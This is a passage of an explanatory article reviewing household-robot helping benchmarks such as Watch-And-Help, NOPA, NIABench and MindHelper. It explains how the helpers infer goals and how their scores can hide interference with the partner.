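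*WatchAct* (2026) also puts watching before acting, but it uses videos of real people. Of its 3,000 tasks, 455 test whether a robot can infer an unstated intention. The videos last 24 seconds on average, and each task also comes with a written instruction, so the robot doesn't have to rely on the demonstration alone.

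## What did the helping agents learn, and how much time did they save?

The inferred goal is only a list of conditions, such as plates being on the table, and the helper still has to meet them in an apartment it has never seen. Puig and colleagues compared several programs for this stage. On the first test set, where every goal stays within one household activity, the planning programs saved the most time. A helper that learned to choose subgoals but relied on a planner for its actions was also useful. The helper that learned to choose both subgoals and actions did no better than one that acted at random.

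### How the helpers differ

Every helper except the random agent has the same two levels as the scripted partner, an upper level that picks subgoals and a lower level that finds the actions. Puig and colleagues chose this design because there are many possible actions, most of which can be taken only under strict conditions, and because the helper sees little of the home and seldom receives a reward.

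Each level can be a planner or a learned policy:

| Helper | Picks subgoals by | Picks actions by | Extra information during the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical planner | Tree search | Regression planning | None |
| Hierarchical planner, true goal | Tree search | Regression planning | True goal, partner's plan |
| Hybrid | Learned policy | Regression planning | None |
| Fully learned agent | Same learned policy | Learned policy | None |
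| Random agent | No subgoals | Chance | None |
| Oracle helper | Tree search | Regression planning | True goal, whole apartment |
| Oracle helper and partner | Tree search | Regression planning | As above, and the partner also knows the whole apartment |

The hierarchical planner needs no training, apart from the goal-inference model that supplies its goal. It is nearly the same program as the scripted partner, with its own view of the apartment and its own belief about where things are. Its programmers supplied the rest of its knowledge, including the rules for what each action requires and changes. A network that starts without those rules has to learn by trial and error that a cabinet must be open before anyone can take a glass out of it. The planner therefore beat the fully learned agent partly because it was given knowledge that the learned agent never received.

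The two oracles show how well a helper could do without the main sources of error. An oracle helper knows what the partner wants and where every object is, so it doesn't have to infer the goal or search for objects. In the last row, the partner doesn't have to search either. If the speedup in that row is measured against an ordinary partner working alone, part of it comes from the partner's better information and would appear even if the helper did nothing.

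### Learning which subgoal to choose

The hybrid helper and the fully learned agent share one upper-level policy, a neural network that receives the visible objects and the goal. It outputs a class of object and a class of place, such as "plate" and "dinner table". Puig and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out choices and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. If a condition requires two plates, it is included twice in the network's summary of the goal, so the policy has some information about how many are needed.

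However, it can't choose between two plates. The program picks a plate at random from those in its guess about the apartment, and the regression planner then works out how to fetch it. The hierarchical planner's tree search treats each plate as a separate subgoal, so it can take the nearer one. This may be one reason the hierarchical planner did better than the hybrid, although Puig and colleagues did not test this.

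During training, the helper gains 2 points whenever a condition in the partner's goal becomes true, no matter which of the two made it true, and loses 0.1 at every step. Suppose the goal is two plates and a wine glass on the table, each object counts separately, and the partner needs 120 steps alone:

- If the helper stands still, it collects 3 × 2 − 120 × 0.1 = −6.
- If its help cuts the task to 80 steps, it collects 3 × 2 − 80 × 0.1 = −2.

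The finished table earns 6 points in both cases, so the helper's contribution shows up only in the 40 steps it saved, which are worth 4 points. The shared reward makes it harder to learn from a single episode, because even an idle helper gains 2 points for every plate the partner lays. But it also has the advantage of eventually crediting the helper for indirect help, such as opening the cabinet where the partner then finds the glass.

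The test reward gives nothing for a partly completed goal. In training, however, each condition met is worth as much as 20 steps, so the policy can learn from episodes that never reach the full goal.

The public code for Watch-And-Help trains the hybrid in two stages of 100,000 episodes each, or about 99 attempts per stage at each of the 1,011 training tasks. The helper teleports to its destinations in the first stage and has to walk in the second. Puig and colleagues don't explain this order in the code's documentation, but the settings suggest a reason. Teleporting shortens the delay between a choice and the reward it earns, and the code uses a discount of 0.95, which makes later rewards count for less. If the discount applies at every step, 2 points count as about 1.55 (2 × 0.95^5) after 5 steps and about 0.15 after 50.

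According to the paper, the policy first learns to complete whole tasks alone, then continues training with the scripted partner present. It therefore learns much of how to choose subgoals while working alone, when nobody else might already be fetching the same plate.

The helper's policy trains only with true goals, whereas the inferred goals in the first test set include about 17 unwanted conditions for every 100 true ones. The policy therefore has no opportunity to learn to allow for errors in the goal, and the hierarchical planner isn't built to allow for them either. If the inferred goal includes a fork that nobody wants, both will treat the fork as part of the task.

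### No penalty for interference

The training reward has no term for getting in the partner's way. If the helper takes a plate off the table and the partner puts it back, the helper loses 0.1 points for each extra step. The paper doesn't specify whether the helper gets another 2 points when the plate is returned. If so, and ignoring the discount, the helper would gain from undoing the partner's work whenever the detour took fewer than 20 steps. Puig and colleagues don't report that the trained helpers did this. They describe work being undone only by a planner that pursued a random goal.

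Later projects addressed interference more directly. When the helper in *NOPA* scores a possible subgoal, it subtracts a penalty for moving objects away from their original places. Zhang and colleagues gave one of their helpers hand-written rules to yield to the person, keep paths clear and prevent deadlocks.

Interference can also mean taking over a job that someone would prefer to do alone. *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses another household simulator, AI2-THOR, to study help for people with limited abilities, such as someone who can't lift a heavy object. Its reward combines progress towards the person's goal with a term for the person's emotional response to the help. The 2021 Watch-And-Help reward gives the same credit for putting a plate on the table whether the partner needed help with it or would have enjoyed doing it.

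### Learning to grab and place

The fully learned agent replaces the regression planner with a second policy that turns a subgoal into individual actions. This network scores how suitable each visible object is as the target of the next action, with an extra option for actions that need no object. It also picks one of six types of action: open, close, grab, put, walk or follow. It can pick an impossible combination, such as opening a fork, which the simulator doesn't carry out.

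Puig and colleagues trained this policy without the partner. In each episode they drew one condition from a full goal and made it the agent's only objective. The agent received a reward of 0.05 for being close to the right object or place, and 10 for grabbing the right object or putting it where it belonged. It would need at least 200 steps to earn as much from being close as from one correct placement.

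They used a curriculum, which means teaching an easier skill before a harder one that depends on it:

1. **Grabbing.** The agent learned to find and pick up the right type of object. An episode ended as soon as it succeeded. This phase lasted 100,000 episodes.
2. **Placing.** The agent kept its grabbing skill and learned to carry the object to the right place and put it down. This phase lasted 26,000 episodes.

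The network also learned to predict which visible objects were within reach. The agent got no reward for these predictions, but Puig and colleagues report that they greatly reduced the training it needed, because the network learned a more useful description of its surroundings by making them.

In the helping test, the fully learned agent usually picked up the right object but then failed to put it in the right place. Comparing it with the hybrid points clearly to the lower level as the main problem, because the two agents differ only in how they carry out a subgoal. The upper level chose reasonable subgoals, and the hybrid did well with the same upper-level policy.

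The reason placing failed is less clear. The agent may have had too little training, since the placing phase had about a quarter as many episodes as the grabbing phase, but Puig and colleagues don't report whether more would have helped. Another possible reason is that the network can select only objects in the agent's view. After picking up a fork in the kitchen, the agent may not see a dinner table, and must then find the right room using only the network's memory. The regression planner works from a guess about the whole apartment, so it always has a table to plan towards.

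The two levels may also have been mismatched. Puig and colleagues trained the upper policy with the regression planner beneath it, which is good at completing subgoals. They trained the lower policy separately and joined the two afterwards. In the combined agent, the upper policy could therefore encounter situations it had rarely seen in training, such as still holding the same fork 50 steps later.

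A helper that fails at the last step brings the goal no closer to completion, because each condition is either true or false. If it finds a fork and carries it across the apartment but stops beside the table without putting the fork on it, its partner still has to fetch a fork.

### Results on the first test set

Puig and colleagues present the success rates, speedups and rewards for this test set in charts. Their text gives the order of the helpers and one statistical test, but no values for the three scores. The order is as follows:

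| Helper | Result on the first test set |
| --- | --- |
| Hierarchical planner, true goal | Best of the helpers that are not oracles |
| Hierarchical planner, inferred goal | Effective help |
| Hybrid, inferred goal | Effective help |
| Fully learned agent | No better than the random agent |
| Random agent | No significant difference from the partner alone |

Comparing the random agent with the partner working alone gave a p-value of 0.17. If random actions made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would turn up about 17% of the time. The test therefore doesn't show that the random agent helped, though a small effect is still possible.

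On the mixed-activity test set, the hierarchical planner's speedup was 0.21, which corresponds to an episode about 17% shorter. Puig and colleagues describe its performance there as significantly worse than on the first set.

In 2023, *NOPA* reported an average speedup of 1.29 for a hierarchical planner given the true goal in Online Watch-And-Help. An episode with exactly that speedup would be 56% shorter. The goals in that test were different and both characters could see the entire apartment, so the figure can't replace the missing values from 2021.

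A speedup above 1 on one task means that help cut the number of steps by more than half, which is more than might be expected from two equally capable workers. One possible explanation is that the helper starts closer to some of the objects and saves the partner a long walk. An average speedup can also exceed 1 when help only halves the average number of steps, because it gives extra weight to the tasks where help worked especially well. Suppose help cuts one 100-step task to 40 steps and another to 60. The joint episodes average 50 steps, but the two speedups are 1.5 and 0.67, which average 1.08.

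Later papers used the planner as a baseline. *NOPA* calls it the best approach from the original test, and *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (2023) describes it as the original test's strongest baseline.

### How the best helper avoided duplicate work

The planner with the true goal avoided duplicating its partner's work by removing the partner's next subgoal from its own list. For example, if the partner was about to fetch plate 12, the planner considered only plate 52 and the wine glass.

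In one example from the conference talk, the goal is to put two cupcakes and a bottle of wine in the fridge. Suppose one cupcake is 4 metres from the partner and 5 metres from the helper, the other is 9 metres from the helper in the opposite direction, and both agents walk one metre per step. A helper that heads for the nearer cupcake walks 4 metres before the partner picks it up, then has to walk 13 metres to the other one, arriving after 17 steps. If the helper knows which cupcake the partner is about to fetch, it goes straight to the other one and arrives after 9 steps.

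Puig and colleagues describe this as reasoning about the partner's future plan, and a caption in their paper uses the word "predicts". In the method they describe, however, the planner uses the partner's plan without any step for working it out from what the helper sees, and it does so only when it also has the true goal. The result shows that knowing a partner's plan is useful, but it is not evidence that the helper could have predicted it.

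The planner with the true goal also differs from the planner with an inferred goal in two ways: it has no unwanted conditions to pursue, and it avoids the partner's next subgoal. The public code has test scripts for a planner with a true, a predicted and a random goal, but none for a planner that has the true goal without the partner's plan. Testing such a planner would have shown how much of the gain came from better goal inference and how much from better coordination. This matters for deciding what to improve, because two characters could still go for the same object even if goal inference were perfect.

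Later helpers had to estimate the partner's next move. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* describes a version of the planner that infers the other agent's intention from observation and adapts its own subgoal. For a simpler task, in which a person carries one object to another, Zhang and colleagues used a rule of thumb in which the helper assumes the person will usually go for the closer object and aims for the other one. With this rule, the helper in the cupcake example would go the right way without access to the partner's plan.

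### Helping by showing where things are

A helper can save time without moving any objects to their destinations. In another example from the conference talk, the partner is looking for wine and the helper opens a cabinet that contains a bottle. The partner sees the bottle and walks over to take it, so it doesn't have to keep searching.

This works because the partner updates its belief at every step from what it can see, no matter who opened the door. Suppose the wine is equally likely to be in any of four closed cabinets in the same room, and the partner opens them in random order until it finds the wine. It is equally likely to open one, two, three or four cabinets, so the average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5.

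If the helper opens one of the four cabinets at random before the partner starts, there is a 25% chance that it finds the wine and the partner doesn't have to open any. Otherwise three cabinets remain, and the partner opens an average of two. The new average is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 cabinets, which saves the partner one search. Even when the helper finds nothing, as it usually does, the partner has one fewer cabinet to check.

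The helper can do all of this without knowing the goal. Puig and colleagues give this as the main reason even a helper that takes random actions sometimes speeds up the task. The effect is probably small, because random actions seldom open the right door at the right time. If four of the roughly 167 actions available at each step open a container within reach, a helper that chooses uniformly at random opens one about every 42 steps. It may also open one in a room the partner can't see into until later, or close it again before the partner arrives.

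A positive speedup therefore doesn't prove that a helper understood what its partner wanted. A planner that searches for wine glasses also opens cabinets, and some of the time saved may come from the partner seeing what is inside. The random agent is a useful baseline for this effect, but only a rough one, because a planner that searches systematically probably opens more doors than an agent that wanders.

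The scripted partner's rule for closing containers could limit this kind of help. If the helper's version of the planner keeps the rule, the helper will apply it based on the goal it has inferred. If it hasn't inferred that the partner wants wine, it could open the right cabinet, see the bottle and shut the door again.

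## Where did helpers get in their partner's way, and does the score show it?

Puig and colleagues saw helpers undo finished work, go for the same object as their partner, stand in the partner's path, and move things that the partner then looked for in the old place. Each of these can add steps and so lower the speedup. But speedup measures only the net steps saved, so a helper that saves many steps can get in the way a lot and still score well. In the test with mixed activities, the best helper made the partner faster on average, but the partner failed more often than it did alone.

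### Undoing finished work

The clearest hindrance came from a helper that Puig and colleagues gave a random goal. It used the same hierarchical planner that helped effectively with an inferred goal. In an example from their conference talk, the partner wants one glass and two forks on the table, while the helper's goal is to have one glass in the dishwasher. If the home has only one suitable glass, the two goals can't both be met.

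The goals conflicted in 40% of all episodes, and in 65% of those where the partner was putting away groceries or preparing a meal. If the five activities were equally common in the test set, the other three would average about 23%.

The lists of goal conditions suggest why food caused the most trouble. All seven foods and drinks that can go in the fridge can also go on the dinner table, and five of them can go on the coffee table, so a partner who is putting away groceries can conflict with a helper that is preparing a meal or bringing snacks to the sofa. Plates, forks and glasses have only two possible destinations. Two goals that use the same type of object don't always conflict, since a home with two apples can have one in the fridge and one on the table. But the helper may take the apple that the partner has just put away if that one is closer.

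These percentages apply only to the helper with a random goal. Puig and colleagues don't report how often goals inferred from the demonstration conflicted with the partner's. *NOPA* cites the 2021 paper for the claim that helping with an uncertain inferred goal often undoes finished work, but the conflicts counted in that paper came from random goals.

A wrong goal does more damage when the helper is competent. The agent that took random actions seldom delivered anything, so it had little chance of undoing its partner's work. The planner with a random goal can repeatedly find a glass, carry it across the kitchen and load it into the dishwasher, even when its partner wants it elsewhere.

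The helper also can't correct its mistake, because its goal stays fixed for the whole episode. Puig and colleagues suggest that a better helper would treat the partner's corrections as evidence. If the partner takes the glass back out of the dishwasher, the helper has probably misunderstood the goal. However, changing direction takes time, as Zhang and colleagues point out in *MindZero* for a simpler task with coloured blocks on a grid. A helper that commits too early to the wrong goal loses that time, but one that waits too long can't save much either.

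### The wine-glass loop

In the worst kind of conflict, the task never ends. Puig and colleagues give an example in which the partner wants a wine glass on the dinner table, along with some other objects, and the helper's goal puts the glass in the dishwasher. With the scripted partner, the episode goes like this:

1. The partner puts the glass on the table and turns to the next object.
2. The helper's condition is still unmet, because the glass isn't in the dishwasher. It takes the glass off the table and loads it.
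3. The partner finds that the glass has gone, so the glass is once again among its unmet conditions. It takes the glass out of the dishwasher and puts it back on the table.
4. The helper's condition is unmet again, and it goes back for the glass.

Both programs are working as designed. Each one compares the home with its own goal and plans as if the glass will stay where the program puts it. Neither has a rule to stop moving an object after it has moved it several times.

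Suppose moving the glass takes seven steps in either direction. A round trip then takes 14 steps, so a loop that begins at step 40 can run 15 times before the episode ends at step 250. The reward is −1, even if everything else is on the table by then.

The helper can keep the loop going only while something besides the glass is missing. If the glass is the last missing object, the partner succeeds as soon as it puts the glass down, before the helper can take it away. People who took the partner's place got out of the loop by leaving the glass until last. The scripted partner has no reason to do this, because it chooses its next subgoal using imagined futures in which nobody removes the glass, so fetching a nearby glass first always looks efficient.

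### Getting in the way

A helper can also hinder its partner when it has the right goal. Puig and colleagues report that their helpers sometimes blocked the partner's path by accident. The planner chooses subgoals and actions, but it doesn't plan the helper's route across the floor or predict the partner's route, so it can't predict when both will reach the same doorway at the same time. They suggest that a better helper would plan its subgoals and path together. They had avoided this because it makes the search much larger.

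In another example from the conference talk, the helper and the partner both try to grab the same fork, and whoever gets there second has made a wasted trip. The planner with the true goal avoided this by using the partner's plan, which the other helpers didn't have.

A helper that blocks its partner's way delays the partner by a few steps each time, or perhaps not at all in an open room. Puig and colleagues give examples of blocked paths and of both agents going for the same fork, but they don't count them, so we can't tell how much these problems lowered the scores.

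### Moving things out of sight

The helper can also mislead its partner while working toward the partner's goal. In an example from the conference talk, the partner wants two apples and a cupcake in the fridge. The helper takes an apple from a cabinet, and the partner later goes back there to get it, falsely believing the apple is still inside.

Suppose the partner is standing at the fridge, six metres from the cabinet, and hasn't seen the helper move the apple from the cabinet to the fridge. Without a helper, the partner would need 15 steps to put the apple in the fridge: six to walk to the cabinet, one to open it, one to grab the apple, six to walk back and one to put the apple in the open fridge. With the helper, the partner walks six steps, opens the cabinet and doesn't find the apple. It wastes seven steps, but the helper still saves it the other eight. If the partner had known where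 the apple was, it would have saved all 15.

After the wasted trip, the partner may keep searching other places for an apple that is already in the fridge until it sees inside the fridge again.

Whether the false belief affects the score depends on what else is left to do. The simulator ends the episode based on the state of the home, not the partner's beliefs. If the apple was the last missing object, the episode ends when the helper puts it in the fridge, even if the partner is halfway to the cabinet. If the cupcake is still missing, the partner's wasted steps delay the finish unless the helper delivers the cupcake in the meantime.

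### Faster on average, but with more failures

Puig and colleagues also tested their hierarchical planner with inferred goals on the mixed-activity test set, where goal inference was much less accurate. The partner completed 95.4% of the episodes alone and 88.6% with this helper, and the speedup was 0.21.

If both figures come from 100 tasks with five runs each, the partner succeeded in 477 of 500 runs alone and 443 with the helper, so failures rose from 23 to 57. The standard errors are about one percentage point for the partner alone and two with the helper, so the 6.8-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

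If the helper had stayed out of the way, the success rate would have stayed at about 95%. The extra failures are the best evidence in the 2021 paper that a helper can do harm even when it acts on an inferred goal rather than a random one.

Puig and colleagues attribute the weaker results to less accurate goal predictions, but they don't explain what went wrong in the failed episodes. Conditions that the model missed probably didn't cause the failures, because the partner can still meet them itself. Conditions that the model wrongly added could do more damage. If the partner wants juice in the fridge but the model predicts juice on the dinner table, the two could move the juice back and forth, like the wine glass. Blocked paths or false beliefs may also have caused some of the failures.

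The average speedup over all episodes can be positive despite the failures because each failure lowers it only by a limited amount. Episodes are limited to 250 steps, so if a task takes the partner 120 steps alone, the worst possible speedup is 120/250 − 1 = −0.52. If it takes 240 steps alone, the worst is only −0.04, even though the partner would have finished alone and now doesn't.

The next table combines the reported success rates with invented episode lengths. In this example, every successful episode takes 120 steps alone and 92 with the helper, and the speedup is relative to a solo run of 120 steps. Puig and colleagues don't specify how failures enter the speedup, so failed episodes count as 250 steps here.

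| | Partner alone | With helper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate (reported) | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| Steps in a successful episode (invented) | 120 | 92 |
| Average speedup | – | 0.21 |
| Average reward | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In this example, the helper saves 28 steps in almost nine out of ten episodes, and the average speedup matches the reported 0.21. The average reward, the paper's combined measure, doesn't improve, because the extra failures cancel the time saved. The example shows that such a speedup can come with no overall gain, but the paper's text doesn't include an average reward for the mixed-activity test, and the real figure depends on how long the episodes were.

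### Hindrances that cost no steps

The scores count only steps and failures, so they miss some hindrances entirely. For each kind of behaviour, the table compares a helper that does it with an otherwise identical helper that doesn't.

| What the helper does | Speedup | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undoes finished work | Lower | Lower if the conflict lasts until step 250 |
| Blocks the partner or goes for the same object | Lower if it delays the finish | Lower only if time runs out |
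| Moves something, so that the partner looks in the old place | Lower if the partner still has work to do | Lower only if time runs out |
| Rearranges things that nobody needs | Unchanged, unless it delays useful help | Usually unchanged |
| Takes over a job that the partner wanted to do | Often higher | Unchanged or higher |
| Startles or crowds the partner | Unchanged | Unchanged |

*NOPA* compared its helper with a version that didn't return unneeded objects to their original places. This version caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home, but its speedup was only marginally lower. Someone living there would notice the difference when looking for the salt the next morning, but the speedup doesn't measure that inconvenience because the episode has ended and the salt wasn't part of the goal.

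Taking over can even raise the score. A helper that lays the whole table by itself gets a high speedup, even if the partner is recovering from an injury and needs the practice.

Startling or crowding a scripted partner doesn't bother it. A helper could follow it closely from room to room or reach past it into a drawer without changing the score, as long as neither action added steps.

An assistant's messages can also be a burden. In *GOMA*, 12 people worked with assistants in VirtualHome that could send them messages, then rated whether the assistant had communicated more than necessary. The researchers had to ask because an unnecessary message may not increase the number of steps a task takes.

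Some of these hindrances would be easy to count from data the simulator already provides. A program could use the scene graph to count how often the helper undoes a condition that was already met, or how many objects end up somewhere new for no reason. A record of the two characters' positions, like the coordinates the simulator has for each object, could show how often the helper comes within a metre of its partner. It would also help to report the share of tasks that took longer with the helper than without it, since an average speedup can hide those tasks. These counts wouldn't measure what a person minds, however. Someone might be happy to have a helper close by in the kitchen but not in the bedroom.

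### A robot that may not interrupt

Two tests from 2026 examine whether a robot holds back when its help would disturb someone or isn't needed. In *Assistance Without Interruption*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied help that leaves the person's plan unchanged. They point out that an interruption adds mental effort and that people need time to get back into a task afterwards. The scripted partner in Watch-And-Help has neither problem, because it makes a new plan at every step anyway.

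Their test, NIABench, runs in AI2-THOR. Each episode contains a fixed list of actions by a person, such as finding a tomato, washing it, taking it to the counter, fetching a knife and cutting it. A language model wrote the episodes from information about the simulated rooms. Three researchers then checked them and marked when the robot should help and what it should do. For example, it could bring the knife to the counter while the person is still at the sink.

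There are 2,000 training episodes, and the seven test tasks range from cutting a tomato to taking a shower. The robot's program receives the person's complete list of steps, including future ones, so it doesn't have to infer a goal. It narrows the possible actions to the 20 most relevant, scores every combination of a step and an action, including doing nothing, and picks the best.

The test has three measures: how many steps the robot saves the person, how often the task is complete at the end, and how often the program picks the action that the researchers marked as best. These are the averages over the seven tasks:

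| Program | Steps saved | Tasks completed | Best action chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.9 | 83.1% | 44.7% |
| RE2, the strongest baseline | 20.1 | 91.7% | 63.1% |
| The researchers' own system | 29.4 | 95.0% | 81.3% |

Timing mattered in the tomato task, where the researchers' system saved 19 steps instead of 29 when it had to choose an action without considering which step it belonged to. The comparison with GPT-4 is less informative about current models because GPT-4 dates from 2023.

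None of the three measures counts interruptions. Instead, a rule in the robot's control program prevents them by making the robot work alongside the person or between steps, without taking objects or space the person needs. This is a reasonable way to build a helper, but it means the results show only how well a program chooses useful actions when the rule already prevents interruptions.

The test also does little to measure whether a robot can tell when to do nothing. Only 5% of the episodes in the dataset need no help. The researchers' system saved at least 13 steps in each of the seven test tasks, so there was something useful to do in all of them.

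Zhang, Bai and colleagues don't report how often the person completes the tasks without the robot, so the completion rate has no baseline like the partner's solo score in the mixed-activity results. If the fixed list of actions always works when nobody interferes, the robot caused the 5% failure rate. If the person sometimes fails alone, the robot may have caused fewer failures or even prevented some.

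### A robot that has to know when to stay still

In *MindHelper*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) do measure whether a robot stays still when nobody needs help. Their test runs in VirtualHome and a second simulator, ThreeDWorld. The robot watches a scene unfold and must decide at each moment whether to act. It should step in only if a person's false belief or unstated goal is stopping them from getting something done.

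In one example, a man called David is wrong about where an apple is. As long as his mistake doesn't affect what he is doing, the robot should do nothing. Once David looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot should get it from the fridge and hand it to him. The helper in Watch-And-Help could create a false belief like this by moving an apple, but it couldn't notice because it had no record of what its partner believed.

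The researchers use these measures:

- **Precise intervention rate:** of the episodes where someone needs help, the share in which the robot steps in during the right period.
- **Precise silence rate:** of the episodes where nobody needs help, the share in which the robot stays still from start to finish.
- **Precision intervention accuracy:** the average of the two rates.
- **Task accuracy:** the share of episodes in which the robot's actions complete the task, which the researchers judged by watching recordings.

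The best system was the researchers' own, MindClaw. It combines language models with a table that lists where each object is and, separately, where each person believes it is. The other systems in this table are models that received the simulator's observations directly:

| System | Intervention rate | Silence rate | Average | Task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 67.81% | 14.36% |
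| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 55.05% | 3.80% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05% | 94.27% | 53.16% | 0% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 50.00% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.61% | 43.31% | 2.25% |

The paper's abstract gives MindClaw's precise intervention rate as 36.63%, but its results give 35.71%, which fits the average of 67.81%. Either way, the robot stepped in at the right time in little more than a third of the episodes where someone needed it, and completed the task in about one in seven.

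A high silence rate is not impressive by itself, because a robot that is switched off would have a silence rate of 100% and an average of 50%. OneThinker, a model designed for reasoning about video, got these scores because it did nothing in any episode. A smaller version of Qwen3-VL stayed still in 98.86% of them. Zhang, Wan and colleagues checked this and conclude that such models avoid acting in general, rather than recognising when nobody needs them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average was below 50%, lower than that of a switched-off robot.

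The natural baseline is therefore an average of 50%. MindClaw scores about 18 points above it and GPT-5.4 about five. In Watch-And-Help, a helper that never moves and isn't in the way has an expected speedup of about zero. The risk there was that the planner would keep working on whatever its goal contained, whereas most of the models in *MindHelper* did too little.

When MindClaw ran without its table of people's beliefs, its task accuracy fell from 14.36% to zero, and it failed to start an action in 76% of the cases that called for one. Its average score fell much less, from 67.81% to 61.39%. Half of that score comes from staying still, which a robot can do without understanding anyone.

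### Can the simulated people object?

Neither test has a partner that can show annoyance. In NIABench, the person is a list of actions that the simulator can replay identically each time. Zhang, Bai and colleagues leave changes in the person's plan to future work. They also tried their robot with a real person in two tasks, peeling an apple and clearing a table. They report that it helped without interrupting, but give no ratings from the person.

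*MindHelper* builds on 590 scenarios from *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The language model GPT-4o drafted the stories, five people removed the implausible ones, and the researchers acted out the rest in the simulators, keeping strictly to the script. In *MindHelper*, the robot can change what happens next, so David can carry on once he has the apple. But none of its measures covers how David feels about being helped. The robot's silence rate falls when it interferes in an episode counted as one where nobody needed help, whether or not anyone was annoyed.

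This still improves on speedup, because a pointless action counts against the robot even if it causes no delay. Later tests use similar rules. *Omni-Life* (2026), a test of AI assistants in daily life, specifies periods in which the assistant must not intervene. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) uses 60 cases to measure how many seconds a robot's response is from the right moment. With OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, the average error was 4.08 seconds for warnings and 12.56 seconds for guidance. These are absolute errors, so a robot that interrupts too early gets the same score as one that helps equally late.

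*HODAgent* (2026) comes closest to including a partner who can object. Its 164 test cases include simulated users with different personas, some of whom interrupt the robot in the middle of a job. The robot has to stop safely, remember what it was doing and continue when asked. The user in each case follows a set policy, so an interruption tests whether the robot obeys, but it isn't necessarily a reaction to something annoying the robot did.

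## Can a helper work out the goal while the task is under way?

The 2021 helpers got their goal from a demonstration and kept it for the whole episode. Online Watch-And-Help has no demonstration, so the helper has to guess the goal from its partner's first few steps, start helping, and revise the guess if the partner does something unexpected. *NOPA* introduced this version in 2023, with a helper of the same name, short for Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance. With the scripted partner, the NOPA helper saved more time than any other helper in the comparison except one that was given the goal at the start.

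### The online test

Each goal belongs to one of five household tasks:

| Task | What the partner wants | Possible goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set the table | One to three plates, the same number of forks, and the same number of either water glasses or wine glasses, on the kitchen table or the coffee table | 12 |
| Load the dishwasher | Three to seven objects, in any mix of forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses | 315 |
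| Stock the fridge | Three to seven objects, in any mix of salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings | 315 |
| Prepare a meal | One to three salmon, the same number of apples, and the same number of either cupcakes or puddings, on the kitchen table, the coffee table or the stove | 18 |
| Get snacks | A remote control, a condiment and chips on the coffee table | 1 |

That makes 661 goals. The helper doesn't receive this list, although one trained on examples can learn which objects tend to go together.

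Some tasks are much easier to guess than others. If the partner puts a fork on the kitchen table, only six goals remain possible, and all six need at least one plate and one glass. If the partner puts a fork in the dishwasher, 205 goals remain possible. The helper then knows where everything should go, but not whether the next object should be another fork or a wine glass.

The researchers generated 6,000 training episodes in five apartments, with the scripted partner working alone. They also made a training set of 300 episodes to test how well a helper does with less data. The test has 100 episodes in two apartments that don't appear in training. The time limit is again 250 steps, and each result is an average over three runs.

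The online test is easier than the original in one respect, because both characters can see the whole apartment, whereas in 2021 each had a limited view. The helper also sees every action its partner takes, so only the partner's goal is hidden from it. The paper calls this a mixed-observability Markov decision process, meaning a step-by-step decision problem in which the agent can see one part of the situation but not another.

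Full visibility makes the partner's behaviour easier to interpret. The partner never has to search, so if it walks to a cabinet, it almost certainly wants something inside. The helper also can't mislead its partner by moving an apple out of sight, or save it a search by opening a cabinet. The researchers planned to extend their method to homes that the helper can only partly see.

### Narrowing down the goal

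Two common ways to infer a goal during a task are neural networks and inverse planning. A neural network can predict a likely goal directly from observations, which is fast but less reliable in unfamiliar situations. Inverse planning is more reliable in those situations but slow when there are hundreds of goals.

An earlier method, presented in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), had already reduced the computation needed for inverse planning by extending its hypothetical plans only as new observations arrive. It also models people as planning only a limited way ahead, so it can infer a goal even from someone who backtracks or makes a mistake they can't undo.

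The NOPA helper uses a network to suggest goals and inverse planning to check them:

1. **Propose.** The network compares the current state of the home with the starting state and proposes 20 goals.
2. **Predict.** For each goal, a planner predicts the partner's next 15 steps.
3. **Check.** Whenever the partner acts, the helper drops every goal whose predicted plan doesn't include that action.
4. **Renew.** If no goals remain, or if 15 steps have passed, the network proposes another 20.

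The procedure is a simple kind of particle filter, which represents a probability distribution by a set of specific guesses called particles. Here, each particle is a proposed goal and its predicted plan. If 11 of 20 particles have a plate going to the kitchen table, the helper treats the probability of that condition as 0.55. Two particles can share a goal but have different plans, so the helper can allow for different orders of actions, such as the partner fetching the glasses before the plates.

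The network's input gives the change in count since the start for each of 136 types of condition. The researchers left out the states in between because the network trains on a partner working alone, and the same task would produce a very different sequence of changes with a helper.

The counts in this input also include changes that the helper made. If the helper wrongly puts a plate on the coffee table, the network receives the same input as if the partner had put it there, so its next proposals could favour the mistaken goal. Watch-And-Help doesn't discuss this possible side effect. Checking the proposals against the partner's actions should catch some of these errors.

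The check is stricter than the usual Bayesian calculation, because a single action outside the predicted plan removes the particle instead of making the goal less likely. It is less harsh because the action can appear anywhere in the 15-step plan and the network can propose the same goal again later. The predictions also suit this partner unusually well, because they come from the partner's own planner.

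However, when the helper's network makes new proposals, it takes into account which objects have moved, but not the route the partner took to get them.

### One episode, step by step

The paper follows one test episode in which the partner sets the kitchen table for three people:

- **Step 2:** The partner walks towards the dishwasher. The helper drops the goals that involve nearby apples and salmon, because those are not in the dishwasher.
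- **Step 8:** The partner picks up a fork. The helper is now confident that the partner is setting a table for at least one person.
- **Step 9:** The helper acts for the first time and goes to get a plate.
- **Step 10:** The partner walks towards the kitchen table, which settles where the plates should go.

After more observations, the helper settles on three place settings.

The fork is so informative because only two of the five tasks, setting the table and loading the dishwasher, involve forks. The partner seems to have taken this fork out of the dishwasher, so it is presumably setting the table. A table-setting goal must include as many plates as forks, so the helper can go for a plate before its partner has touched one.

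### Choosing what to help with

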